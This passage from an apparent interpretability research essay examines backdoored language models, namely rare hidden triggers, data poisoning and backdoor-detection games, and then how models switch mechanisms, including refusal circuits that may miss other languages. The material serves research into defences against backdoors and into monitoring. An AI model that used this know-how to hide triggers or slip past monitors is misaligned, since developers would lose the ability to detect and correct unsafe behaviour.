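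### Whether training would produce such a switch

An attacker builds these backdoors deliberately. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce harmful behavior triggered by nine meaningless tokens, particularly if those tokens never occur together in the training data. So P(B)/P(A) may be tiny before the team runs any experiments.

This seems to me the best reason to doubt that most models contain arbitrary triggers, but it does not rest on the sampled prompts, and it only helps a developer who knows both where the training data came from and who could alter the model. It is a weaker reason to doubt semantic triggers, since training can easily reward different behaviour in different situations.

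Many attackers do not control the training procedure and can only poison the data, by adding examples that pair the trigger with the harmful response. Kaneko proved that if the trigger test enters training only through the labels of these examples, such an attacker cannot install a test that works but is too hard for anyone else to learn. The training run has learned the test from those labels, so a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can repeat the process and obtain a similar test.

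Kaneko checked this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger tests that each depended on a secret key. The attacker and the defender both succeeded as they got more data when the key was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key made the test as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

The defender in Kaneko's theorem needs example prompts that contain the trigger, and a team with a clean sample has none. A fixed nine-token string, for example, is easy to learn from labelled examples but almost impossible to find by random sampling. So the theorem rules out the most extreme kind of hidden trigger for one class of attackers, but it does not make clean samples more informative.

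### When a defender can recognise a trigger on arrival

A developer may not need to find the trigger in advance if a monitor can recognise it when somebody uses it. Christiano and colleagues analyse this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance selects the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
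4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description. If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be too hard for the game to be interesting, because the clean function could serve as the backdoored one and vice versa.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about 1 − c·d·ε, where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If the formula gives less than one half, the defender can do no better than guess. Defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

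The defender draws small random samples of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and learns new functions from them. These samples are unlikely to include any input where the backdoor matters, so the new functions mostly predict what the clean function would do. When an input arrives, the defender flags it if a majority of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on it. Rarer triggers are easier to catch this way because the samples are less likely to contain them, whereas testing a model on sampled prompts is more likely to miss them.

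The method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. They also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist. This class is so broad that the attacker can disguise the backdoored function completely.

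Decision trees show how inspecting a model's internals can help. A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of yes/no questions about it. If all inputs are equally likely, an exception for very few of them requires a long series of questions, so the defender can flag any input that takes an unusually long path through the tree. This check takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no other examples. Ideally, interpretability would provide this sort of defence for large language models, but nobody has an equivalent guarantee for them.

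Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the game also differs from deceptive alignment, where the trigger would come from the architecture and training data rather than a random draw. Their positive results may therefore not carry over. But a developer with the whole training history knows more than the defender in the game.

### Whether the hardness assumptions still stand

AI systems have recently refuted or weakened several beliefs about which problems are hard. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that any algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the new running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n). This is less than exponential but still much more than polynomial, so it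 does not provide an efficient way to invert one-way functions, and the black-box theorem still holds.

The lattice results announced in November bear more directly on the white-box theorem. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, distinguishes unstructured lattices from structured ones, whose extra algebraic properties make cryptography faster. Anthropic found a much faster quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the company found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that they are secure. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so these results don't break their assumption either.

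The position could change quickly. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a US National Security Agency notice of 2 December cites new discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", without giving details. Breaking one system, such as RSA, would not refute the black-box theorem, which requires only that some one-way function exists. None of these results settles whether planted clique is hard or whether efficient obfuscation is possible.

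Sampled prompts would be no better at revealing a nine-token trigger even if all the cryptographic assumptions failed, because the argument from the toy model depends only on counting strings. The assumptions matter when someone replies that a defender could analyse the weights instead.

### Which safety claims the argument defeats

A mechanism that worked on sampled prompts cannot, on its own, show that a behaviour is absent. The same problem affects some claims about averages, because someone who knows the trigger can type it on the first attempt and share it with others, as with a new jailbreak.

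Many uses of interpretability do not depend on the absence of a trigger. A team can still explain why a model refused 300 requests, trace a harmful output after it has occurred, or build a monitor that catches some attacks. A claim of absence can also hold if it is supported by a secure training history, an analysis of the weights, or a complete check of a small enough set of inputs. For example, a team could add each of the 128,000 tokens to the end of each of its 300 requests. This takes 38.4 million runs and could show that no single token, added in that position, makes the model comply with any of those requests. Checking every pair of tokens would take about 5 trillion runs.

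## How language models use different mechanisms in different contexts

Language models can switch between mechanisms even without a backdoor. They may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms, depending partly on everyday features of the prompt, such as the order of two names or the length of a list.

### Two name orders in IOI

Wang and colleagues described a single circuit for IOI and tested it on both name orders. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. They started with the heads that directly affect the answer and looked for the earlier signals that made each head attend where it did. To find these, they calculated how the head's attention would change without each signal and removed the most important signals until the attention fell below a threshold. They repeated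 this for the components that had sent those signals.

The prompts covered both name orders and 15 wordings, and were grouped by how much their circuits overlapped. In GPT-2 small, the prompts split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, the prompts grouped by wording instead.

One of GPT-2 small's name mover heads copies the answer whether it is the first or second name in the prompt, but it uses different signals to locate it. In one prompt, Jack and Kelly go to a garden and Jack gives a basketball to somebody, so the answer is Kelly, the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair", which causes the name mover to attend to Kelly. When the answer comes first, this signal can't identify it, so the head relies on more general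 cues about parallel structure.

The split into two groups is better supported than this description of it, because a language model wrote the labels and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that passed a statistical test. Wang and colleagues' algorithm gives the right answer for both orders, so checking its predictions would not reveal the split.

### Three ways to look up a fact in the prompt

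Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" To answer, it has to connect Tim with tea, which researchers call entity binding. Earlier studies, mostly with two or three such pairs, concluded that models do this by position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism works out that the question is about the fourth pair and returns the item from that pair.
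- The lexical mechanism finds the pair containing "Tim" and returns the word bound to him.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer, an internal signal that leads directly to the word "tea".

All three mechanisms give "tea", so the model's answer can't show which one it used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues told them apart with an interchange intervention. They ran the model on a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?", and copied its activation at the last token into the run on the first prompt. Each mechanism would then produce a different answer to the first prompt.

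| Mechanism | Information in the copied activation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

A test on Gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, used lists of 20 groups. The positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list, but it explained only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The lexical mechanism was stronger when the requested word came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism was stronger when that word came first. The architecture helps explain this, because each token can draw information only from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the model can't store "tea" at the position of "Tim", so it can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking up "tea" there.

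The patch could also have produced the reflexive result by carrying over the finished answer. To check, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first prompt. Patching at the same layer did not make the model say "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier activation therefore seems to hold a pointer to the answer, which doesn't work if the word is absent from the first prompt.

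They also fitted a formula to the model's responses to these patches. It adds the three contributions, with weights that depend on position. Its predictions scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. A purely positional account scored 0.44, below the 0.5 from treating every group as equally likely, but it allowed no spread to neighbouring groups. With spread allowed, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84. Much of the gap therefore came from treating the positional signal as exact, rather than from leaving out the other two mechanisms.

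The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The mixture also changed as the researchers lengthened the text by adding filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. The lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became slightly stronger. An account based only on short texts could therefore be wrong about longer ones.

### Several contributions to one answer

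A model can also use several mechanisms on the same prompt and add up their results. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports this for Pythia-2.8b completing "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read the subject and promote words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read the relation and promote countries in general, such as "Italy" and "Spain". A third group does both, and the MLPs also promote countries. The model answers "Italy" because all of these components promote it.

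The main evidence was a calculation, not an intervention. A model's logits are approximately a sum of contributions from its components, so it is possible to calculate how much each head adds to the logit for "Italy" and which earlier tokens that contribution came from. The heads that attend to the subject are not very selective, and one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. Only the sum of the contributions produces the right answer, and which heads contribute to it depends on the subject and the relation.

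Arithmetic seems to involve many more contributions. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B and three other models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they found a circuit in Llama3-8B with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations. Within it, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to answer accurately, and 91% of these neurons followed simple rules. One neuron, for example, raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even or lies in some interval. Each rule raises the correct answer's logit slightly, and together they usually make it the highest.

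The researchers then disabled all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on prompts where the rule applied fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on prompts where it did not apply. Other rules still supported the right answer, which partly explains why accuracy did not fall further. The important neurons also varied by operation, with about 45% of those for each operation important only for that one.

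New numbers can activate rules that earlier tests hardly exercised, and the circuit's average faithfulness does not show which rules those tests covered. This is true even if one reasonably calls the whole collection of rules a single mechanism.

A faithful circuit can combine largely unrelated mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using equal numbers of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on binding, at least as high as that of the circuit found on each task alone. But the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on binding, and the binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The combined circuit worked on both tasks because it contained connections from both circuits.

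### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a component to learn what it does, other components may compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer during factual recall and found that another layer compensated. The models were trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training, so they had not learned self-repair from it.

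Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct contribution. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when a researcher removes that contribution. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

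"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports ablating individual heads in several families of models on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and finding self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better after losing a head. Perhaps 30% of the effect came from a normalisation step near the end of the model, which rescales the running total. If an ablation makes the total smaller, this step amplifies what is left.

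Wang and colleagues had already found that backup name movers in the IOI circuit compensate when the three main ones are disabled. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that disabling the main name movers together with eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any test of single components in the intact model.

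To solve this, they measure how much each head matters with the main name movers present and again with them disabled, then rank the heads by the increase. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they disabled other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking no longer picked out the backups. The increase therefore depends on which heads are disabled, not just on how much disabling them disrupts the model.

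Whether backups really "take over" is less clear. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes part of the IOI case to heads that lower the logit of a word the model is already about to predict. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", these heads have less to suppress, so they lower its logit less.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much self-repair comes from units that already oppose a signal in the intact model, so ablating the signal removes that opposition. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and varied the strength λ of the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. λ = 1 is the normal signal, λ = 0 removes it, and λ = −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. For 68 of the 81 downstream units they tested, the unit's contribution followed a sloping line, E(λ) = a + γλ, rather than staying flat and then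 jumping, as it would if a backup switched on when the signal failed. For 52 of these 68 units, γ was negative, which means they push against the signal even in the intact model.

Seven of the ten testable IOI heads behaved in the same way. This suggests that many apparent backup heads do the same job before and after the ablation, although the other three leave open the possibility that some backups are dormant before it.

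A small effect from an ablation is hard to interpret. Chughtai and colleagues patched several heads that attend to the relation, saw no average loss of performance, and concluded that these heads do not depend on the subject. But the result would look the same if other components had compensated for the patching.

A test can also create a mechanism that the intact model does not use. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts that repeat both names. One prompt introduces John and Mary, adds that Mary was happy, and ends with "John gave a drink to". The algorithm of discarding repeated names should fail here because it leaves no name to output. The full model still preferred "Mary", with an average logit difference of 2.12, but the IOI circuit on its own did better, at 2.72.

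This happened because the researchers had isolated the circuit by ablating every connection outside it, including those that would have carried information about the second "Mary" to the duplicate token heads. Those heads could detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit suppressed "John" and got the right answer by a method that the full model does not use.

### Telling four situations apart

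When a model behaves the same way in a new context, the components responsible may be related to the original ones in any of four ways. The table lists the experimental results that would point to each.

| Situation | Results in the new context |
|---|---|
| Same parts, same job | The original circuit matches the model, and signals copied from the old context have the predicted effects |
| Same parts, different job | Ablating the original parts still disrupts the behaviour, but they respond to different signals or promote different outputs |
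| Extra parts join | The original parts still matter, but the circuit matches the model only after the researcher adds components or connections |
| Different parts | Ablating the original parts has little effect, and ablating another set disrupts the behaviour |

In indirect object identification (IOI), the same parts appear to do the same job when the prompt has a longer opening clause, since Wang and colleagues could copy the S-inhibition signal from longer prompts with almost no change in the result. In Pythia-2.8b, one head matters for recalling both sports and countries, so its job depends on the relation. Nainani and colleagues found that when both names repeat in an IOI prompt, GPT-2 small uses every head in the original circuit plus some extra connections.

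Models seem to use completely different parts less often within a single task. Rai and colleagues found that two circuits for variants of a task typically shared nearly half of their combined connections, even when each circuit failed on the other variant's prompts.

If a behaviour survives in a new context after a researcher ablates the parts that originally produced it, the model may normally use different parts in that context, or backup parts may have taken over through self-repair. To distinguish these cases, the researcher can ablate the newly found parts while leaving the original ones intact. The behaviour should suffer if the new parts normally produce it in this context, but change little if they are dormant backups. If either set can produce the behaviour alone, only ablating both will disrupt it.

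Whether two contexts use the same parts of a model also depends on how finely researchers divide it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models. They compared each example's circuit with the components that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median overlap was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

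The high figure is less reassuring because ablating another task's heads and MLPs reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own. The choice of method also matters, because the circuits that two standard methods found for the same task were less similar than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks. Comparing contexts therefore requires using the same method and the same level of detail in both.

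### Constant behaviour with a changing cause

Suppose a model refuses 99% of weapons requests in English and 99% in French. Training rewards refusals however the model produces them, so these rates are about as likely with two refusal mechanisms as with one. They are almost no evidence that a circuit found on English requests also explains the French refusals. If the mechanisms differ, a monitor that reads the English circuit might miss French requests, and further training might damage refusal in one language but not the other.

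Having several mechanisms can also be useful, because a jailbreak that defeats one may leave another working. The number of mechanisms matters mainly when the developer relies on a particular circuit to predict refusals or detect failures.

Different versions of a model can also use different mechanisms for the same task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks that all learned the same task perfectly. They then searched each network for the smallest set of units that carried the key variable in at least 90% of interchange interventions. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. Among six models with GPT-2 small's architecture, all at least 98.9% accurate on indirect object identification (IOI), the original needed three attention heads and the five retrained versions needed two.

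He and colleagues also saw the number of heads in one language model go from two to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy stayed steady. A circuit may stop being the right explanation after further training even if the model's test scores do not change, so a developer would need to repeat the internal experiments before relying on the old explanation.

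## Testing whether an explanation transfers to new contexts

A model can answer correctly in a new context by using a different mechanism, so a developer who wants to rely on a circuit there has to test the circuit itself. A transfer test checks whether an explanation found in one context is still faithful in another. Rai and colleagues ran such tests on four tasks and three models, and other researchers could follow the same steps with little change.

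### The procedure

1. Write variants of the prompts that keep the task the same but change one feature. For indirect object identification (IOI), one can change the syntax by swapping the order of the names, the complexity by adding a third person, or the domain by replacing Mary and John with "Person X" and "Person Y".
2. Check that the model can do the task on every variant, since a circuit can't explain a success that does not occur.
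3. Find a circuit on each variant separately, with the same method and the same size limit. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts per variant and kept the 5% of connections that mattered most.
4. Score every circuit on fresh prompts from every variant. They used 200 per variant.
5. Compare each transferred circuit with the circuit found on the variant being tested.
6. Check whether the difference is larger than sampling noise.

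The score is a normalised version of faithfulness. Let s be the average logit difference on the test prompts, M the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the model with every connection ablated. Then

f(C) = [s(C) − s(∅)] / [s(M) − s(∅)],

so 1 means that the circuit matches the model on average and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. If Cᵢ is the circuit found on variant i, its shortfall on variant j is

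Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ on j) − f(Cᵢ on j).

Both terms use the same test prompts. If variant j is hard to capture with any circuit of that size, both scores will be low, so the shortfall will not count this difficulty as a failure to transfer.

To estimate the noise, Rai and colleagues drew two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's 200 test prompts and scored the variant's own circuit on each. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the noise floor at the difference in scores that 95% of the pairs stayed within. The median floor was 5.6 points, where 100 points is a faithfulness of 1. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The floor accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the choice of discovery prompts. A stricter test would also repeat the search for each circuit, because searching on new prompts of the same kind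 can produce a noticeably different circuit.

If both circuits transfer, each contains enough of the model to handle both variants, as expected if the variants share a mechanism. If neither transfers, the variants probably rely on at least partly different mechanisms. If only one transfers, the result is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct but share some parts.

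To support a claim about deployment, a circuit found on test prompts must also explain deployment inputs. Transfer only in the other direction, from deployment inputs to test prompts, would not help, because the developer is starting from the circuit found on test prompts.

### Results for 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues built 32 variants and compared pairs that differed in one respect. The tasks were IOI, entity binding, addition and completing a repeated sequence of names.

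| Task | Both transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 272 transfers, counting each direction separately, 172 (63%) succeeded. Entity binding accounted for 101 of the 136 pairs, mostly because a list of eight items gives 28 pairs of positions to compare, so 63% is not a general success rate for circuits. Sequence completion transferred every time, so changing the prompt does not always change the mechanism.

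The largest drop that Rai and colleagues highlight is for entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts list eight objects in eight boxes and then ask what one box contains. On questions about the eighth box, the circuit found using those questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found using questions about the first box scored 0.27. The paper's main text gives the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts as 0.93, but the full results give it as 0.80.

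The first-box circuit scored 0.80, 0.89, 0.78, 0.75, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.68 on the first seven boxes, then fell to 0.27 on the eighth. An analyst who stopped at the seventh box, or who reported only the average of 0.70 over all eight, would have missed most of the decline. This sudden drop fits the finding of Gur-Arieh and colleagues that models rely more on position at the ends of a list than in the middle.

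The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms. Three of them came from replacing names with letters in IOI, one in each of the three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, while the circuit found on letters scored 0.83. On names, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the name circuit scored 0.73. The evidence is less clear for two of the seven pairs, where the smaller shortfall exceeded the noise floor by less than two points.

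### Why a score above 1 is a failure

A score above 1 means the isolated circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The explanation fails in this case, because a circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its weaknesses. If a refusal circuit refused more reliably than the full model, a developer relying on it would expect the model to refuse some requests that it actually answers.

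Rai and colleagues counted only shortfalls, so a circuit that overshot the model passed their test. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on lists of eight pairs scored 1.98 on lists of two, where the native circuit scored 1.11. The circuit found on lists of two scored 0.68 on lists of eight, where the native circuit scored 1.06. Under their rule, the first circuit transferred and the second did not. Both would fail under a rule based on distance from 1, the score of a circuit that matches the model. The table therefore probably understates how often circuits failed to match the model.

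An older experiment shows how an overshoot can arise. In 2024, Nainani and colleagues tested the original IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on three forms of prompt, all with "Mary" as the right answer. The original form names John twice and Mary once. The second adds the sentence "Mary was happy", and the third adds both that sentence and "Mary sat on a bench". The team measured faithfulness more simply, by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's.

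| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The extra mentions of Mary cut the model's preference for the right answer by almost two thirds, while the circuit's preference hardly changed. With three mentions, the circuit's error was 1.947, which is larger than the model's logit difference, so predicting no preference between the names would have been more accurate.

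The ablation produced this success by removing the evidence that "Mary" was also repeated, which left the circuit only "John" to suppress. Since "John" is the wrong answer in every prompt, the ablation in effect supplied the solution. The attention patterns support this account. When prompts mentioned Mary twice, one S-inhibition head in the full model attended about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it gave "John" more than twice as much attention.

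Nainani and colleagues then looked for a circuit for each longer form. They kept all 26 heads and added ten connections for each extra mention of Mary, which lowered the scores to 0.765 for two mentions and 0.778 for three. This is a large improvement for three mentions, but the average error for two mentions shrank only from 28.5% to 23.5%, so the better reason to accept the added connections is that patching them individually changed the output.

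Ratios can also mislead when the model barely prefers one answer. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured the distance from perfect faithfulness, |1 − f|, on single prompts. For one prompt, it was 0.267 with 31 connections but about 80 with a larger circuit. Such extreme values mostly occurred when the denominator of f was close to zero, and the raw difference between the circuit and the model tended to be small in those cases. Rai and colleagues excluded one pair of variants for a similar reason, because its noise floor was about 122 points. Researchers should therefore report the raw difference next to the ratio. In Nainani and colleagues' experiment, the raw difference confirms that the failure was real.

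### Different circuits that may do the same job

Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, written in several templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement (such as choosing "is" or "are") fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also varied with the template on two other tasks and in a second model. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues concluded that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. They also concluded that nobody can reliably predict how changing a known circuit will affect the model's behavior on prompts with an unfamiliar template.

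Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. They studied a copying task, in which a model that reads "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D", and varied only how common the words were. The five conditions were four bands of word frequency and a control set that mixed the bands in natural proportions. With three independent samples per condition in each of five models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), they obtained 75 circuits.

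Connections found in only one condition also helped in the others. In a model with 410 million parameters, adding them to the connections shared by all five conditions raised accuracy by 45.0 points on the condition they came from and by 43.4 points on the others. Across the five models, 81% to 97% of the benefit carried over. The circuits still looked specialised, because those for rare words were larger in four of the five models, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". Their explanation is that several routes through the model can do the same job, and small differences between samples determine which the search keeps.

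These findings conflict less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues mostly compared which connections the circuits contained, so the model could be using interchangeable routes for different templates. Their main evidence about function is a single case in which they patched a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs in another, and this made the model favour singular verbs instead. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured function, but they changed only the words, not the template. When they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, 94% to 99% of the benefit carried over, but they again varied only word frequency.

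Rai and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by changing the wording and measuring what the circuits did. Name order in IOI is a useful case because Franco and colleagues had found separate groups of circuits for the two orders in GPT-2 small but had not tested whether the circuits transfer. The circuit found on subject-first prompts scored 0.55 on the other order, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit found on that order. The other circuit scored only 0.52 on subject-first prompts, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on them. A slower search method, which ablates each connection directly, also found that transfer worked better from subject-first prompts to the other order than the reverse. The difference between the two circuits is therefore at least partly functional, which fits the different signals that Franco and colleagues traced for the two orders.

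### Tests that separate the two readings

The basic test is to score every circuit on every context, but it needs a baseline for how much circuits differ when they are found on separate samples of the same context. If they differ as much as circuits from different contexts do, the context explains little of the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches per context and keeping the connections that appear in most of them.

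The evaluation should also keep only the connections that the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. In the copying experiment, this looser method raised the measured accuracy of the shared connections by 22 to 85 points, depending on the model. A circuit tested this way can appear to transfer even though it depends on connections outside the explanation.

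Transfer can look one-way because one circuit is larger than the other. In the largest copying model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On subject-verb agreement, where those circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Rai and colleagues removed the difference in size by giving every circuit 5% of the connections, but that may be enough for one variant and too little for another. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show whether a one-way result depends on the size chosen.

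A more direct test is to add context-specific connections to a shared core, as in the copying experiment. If the connections belong to a separate mechanism, they should help mainly in their own context. To check that this test can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six networks, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the opposite. This established that the networks had two separate mechanisms before anyone searched for circuits.

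| Measurement | Copying with different words | Networks with two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits from the same condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of circuits from different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Share of the benefit that carried over | 81% to 97% | −6% |

Overlap here is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The contrast is strong evidence that the method can tell one mechanism from two in small networks where the mechanisms are cleanly separated. The method may be less sensitive in a large pretrained model, where mechanisms share parts and contribute to the same answer.

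Interchange interventions can test whether two contexts use the same internal signals. In the copying models above 70 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the activation at the last position with one from a prompt in another frequency band. This patch switched the output to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and patches within a band worked no better. But the patches worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the activation may already contain the finished answer. The results show that the model represents the answer in the same way across bands, but they are weaker evidence that it computes the answer in the same way.

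Researchers can also ablate the parts that seem specific to one context and measure how much performance drops in both, as in the networks with two rules. Self-repair can hide the drop, and Li and Subramani's cross-task ablations show that a drop alone is not evidence of a specific role. A useful comparison therefore includes ablating equally important parts from an unrelated task.

### Common errors

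**Pooling contexts before discovery.** Standard search methods average each connection's importance over all the prompts and return one circuit, even if the prompts rely on different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found a faithful circuit of this kind on a mixture of arithmetic and entity binding prompts. Of its connections, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither. With their main method, mixed circuits were faithful to both tasks in all ten combinations of tasks and model that they tried. With a cruder method, this was true in seven of nine. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but 0.08 on binding, so pooling can also miss one of the mechanisms.

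Their remedy is to group the prompts before looking for circuits. They measure how much each connection matters on each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns, and find a circuit for each group. When they mixed whole tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task, although the method wasn't given the task labels. The method also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed both ways. The resulting circuits split clearly by variant in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth. Circuits from random groups did so in two.

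For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to supply the number of groups within each task, because the automatic rule typically produced ten groups for a set with two or three variants. Grouping can therefore suggest contexts to test, but the transfer test still has to confirm them. A developer would also need to decide which group a new input belongs to, which remains an open problem.

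On its own, an overlap of about 0.5 between circuits is almost no help in predicting whether a circuit will transfer. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even circuits found on two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58.

Testing only the variants that the analyst thought of can miss contexts where the explanation fails. Wang and colleagues included both name orders in their original IOI prompts but had no reason to look for a separate circuit for each. Grouping prompts by the model's internal patterns can reveal such a division, but only among prompts that somebody has collected. A sample of real user messages can include contexts that no analyst would have written, though it may still miss rare ones.

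Researchers can also use the explanation to choose variants. Nainani and colleagues noticed that the IOI algorithm assumes only one name is repeated, so they wrote prompts that broke this assumption. For a refusal circuit found on direct requests in English, the corresponding test would change whatever the circuit seems to detect, such as an explicit mention of a weapon, while keeping the request equally harmful. Even well-chosen variants measure only typical performance in each context, so finding the worst inputs requires a deliberate search.

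## Using a known mechanism to predict behaviour on unseen inputs

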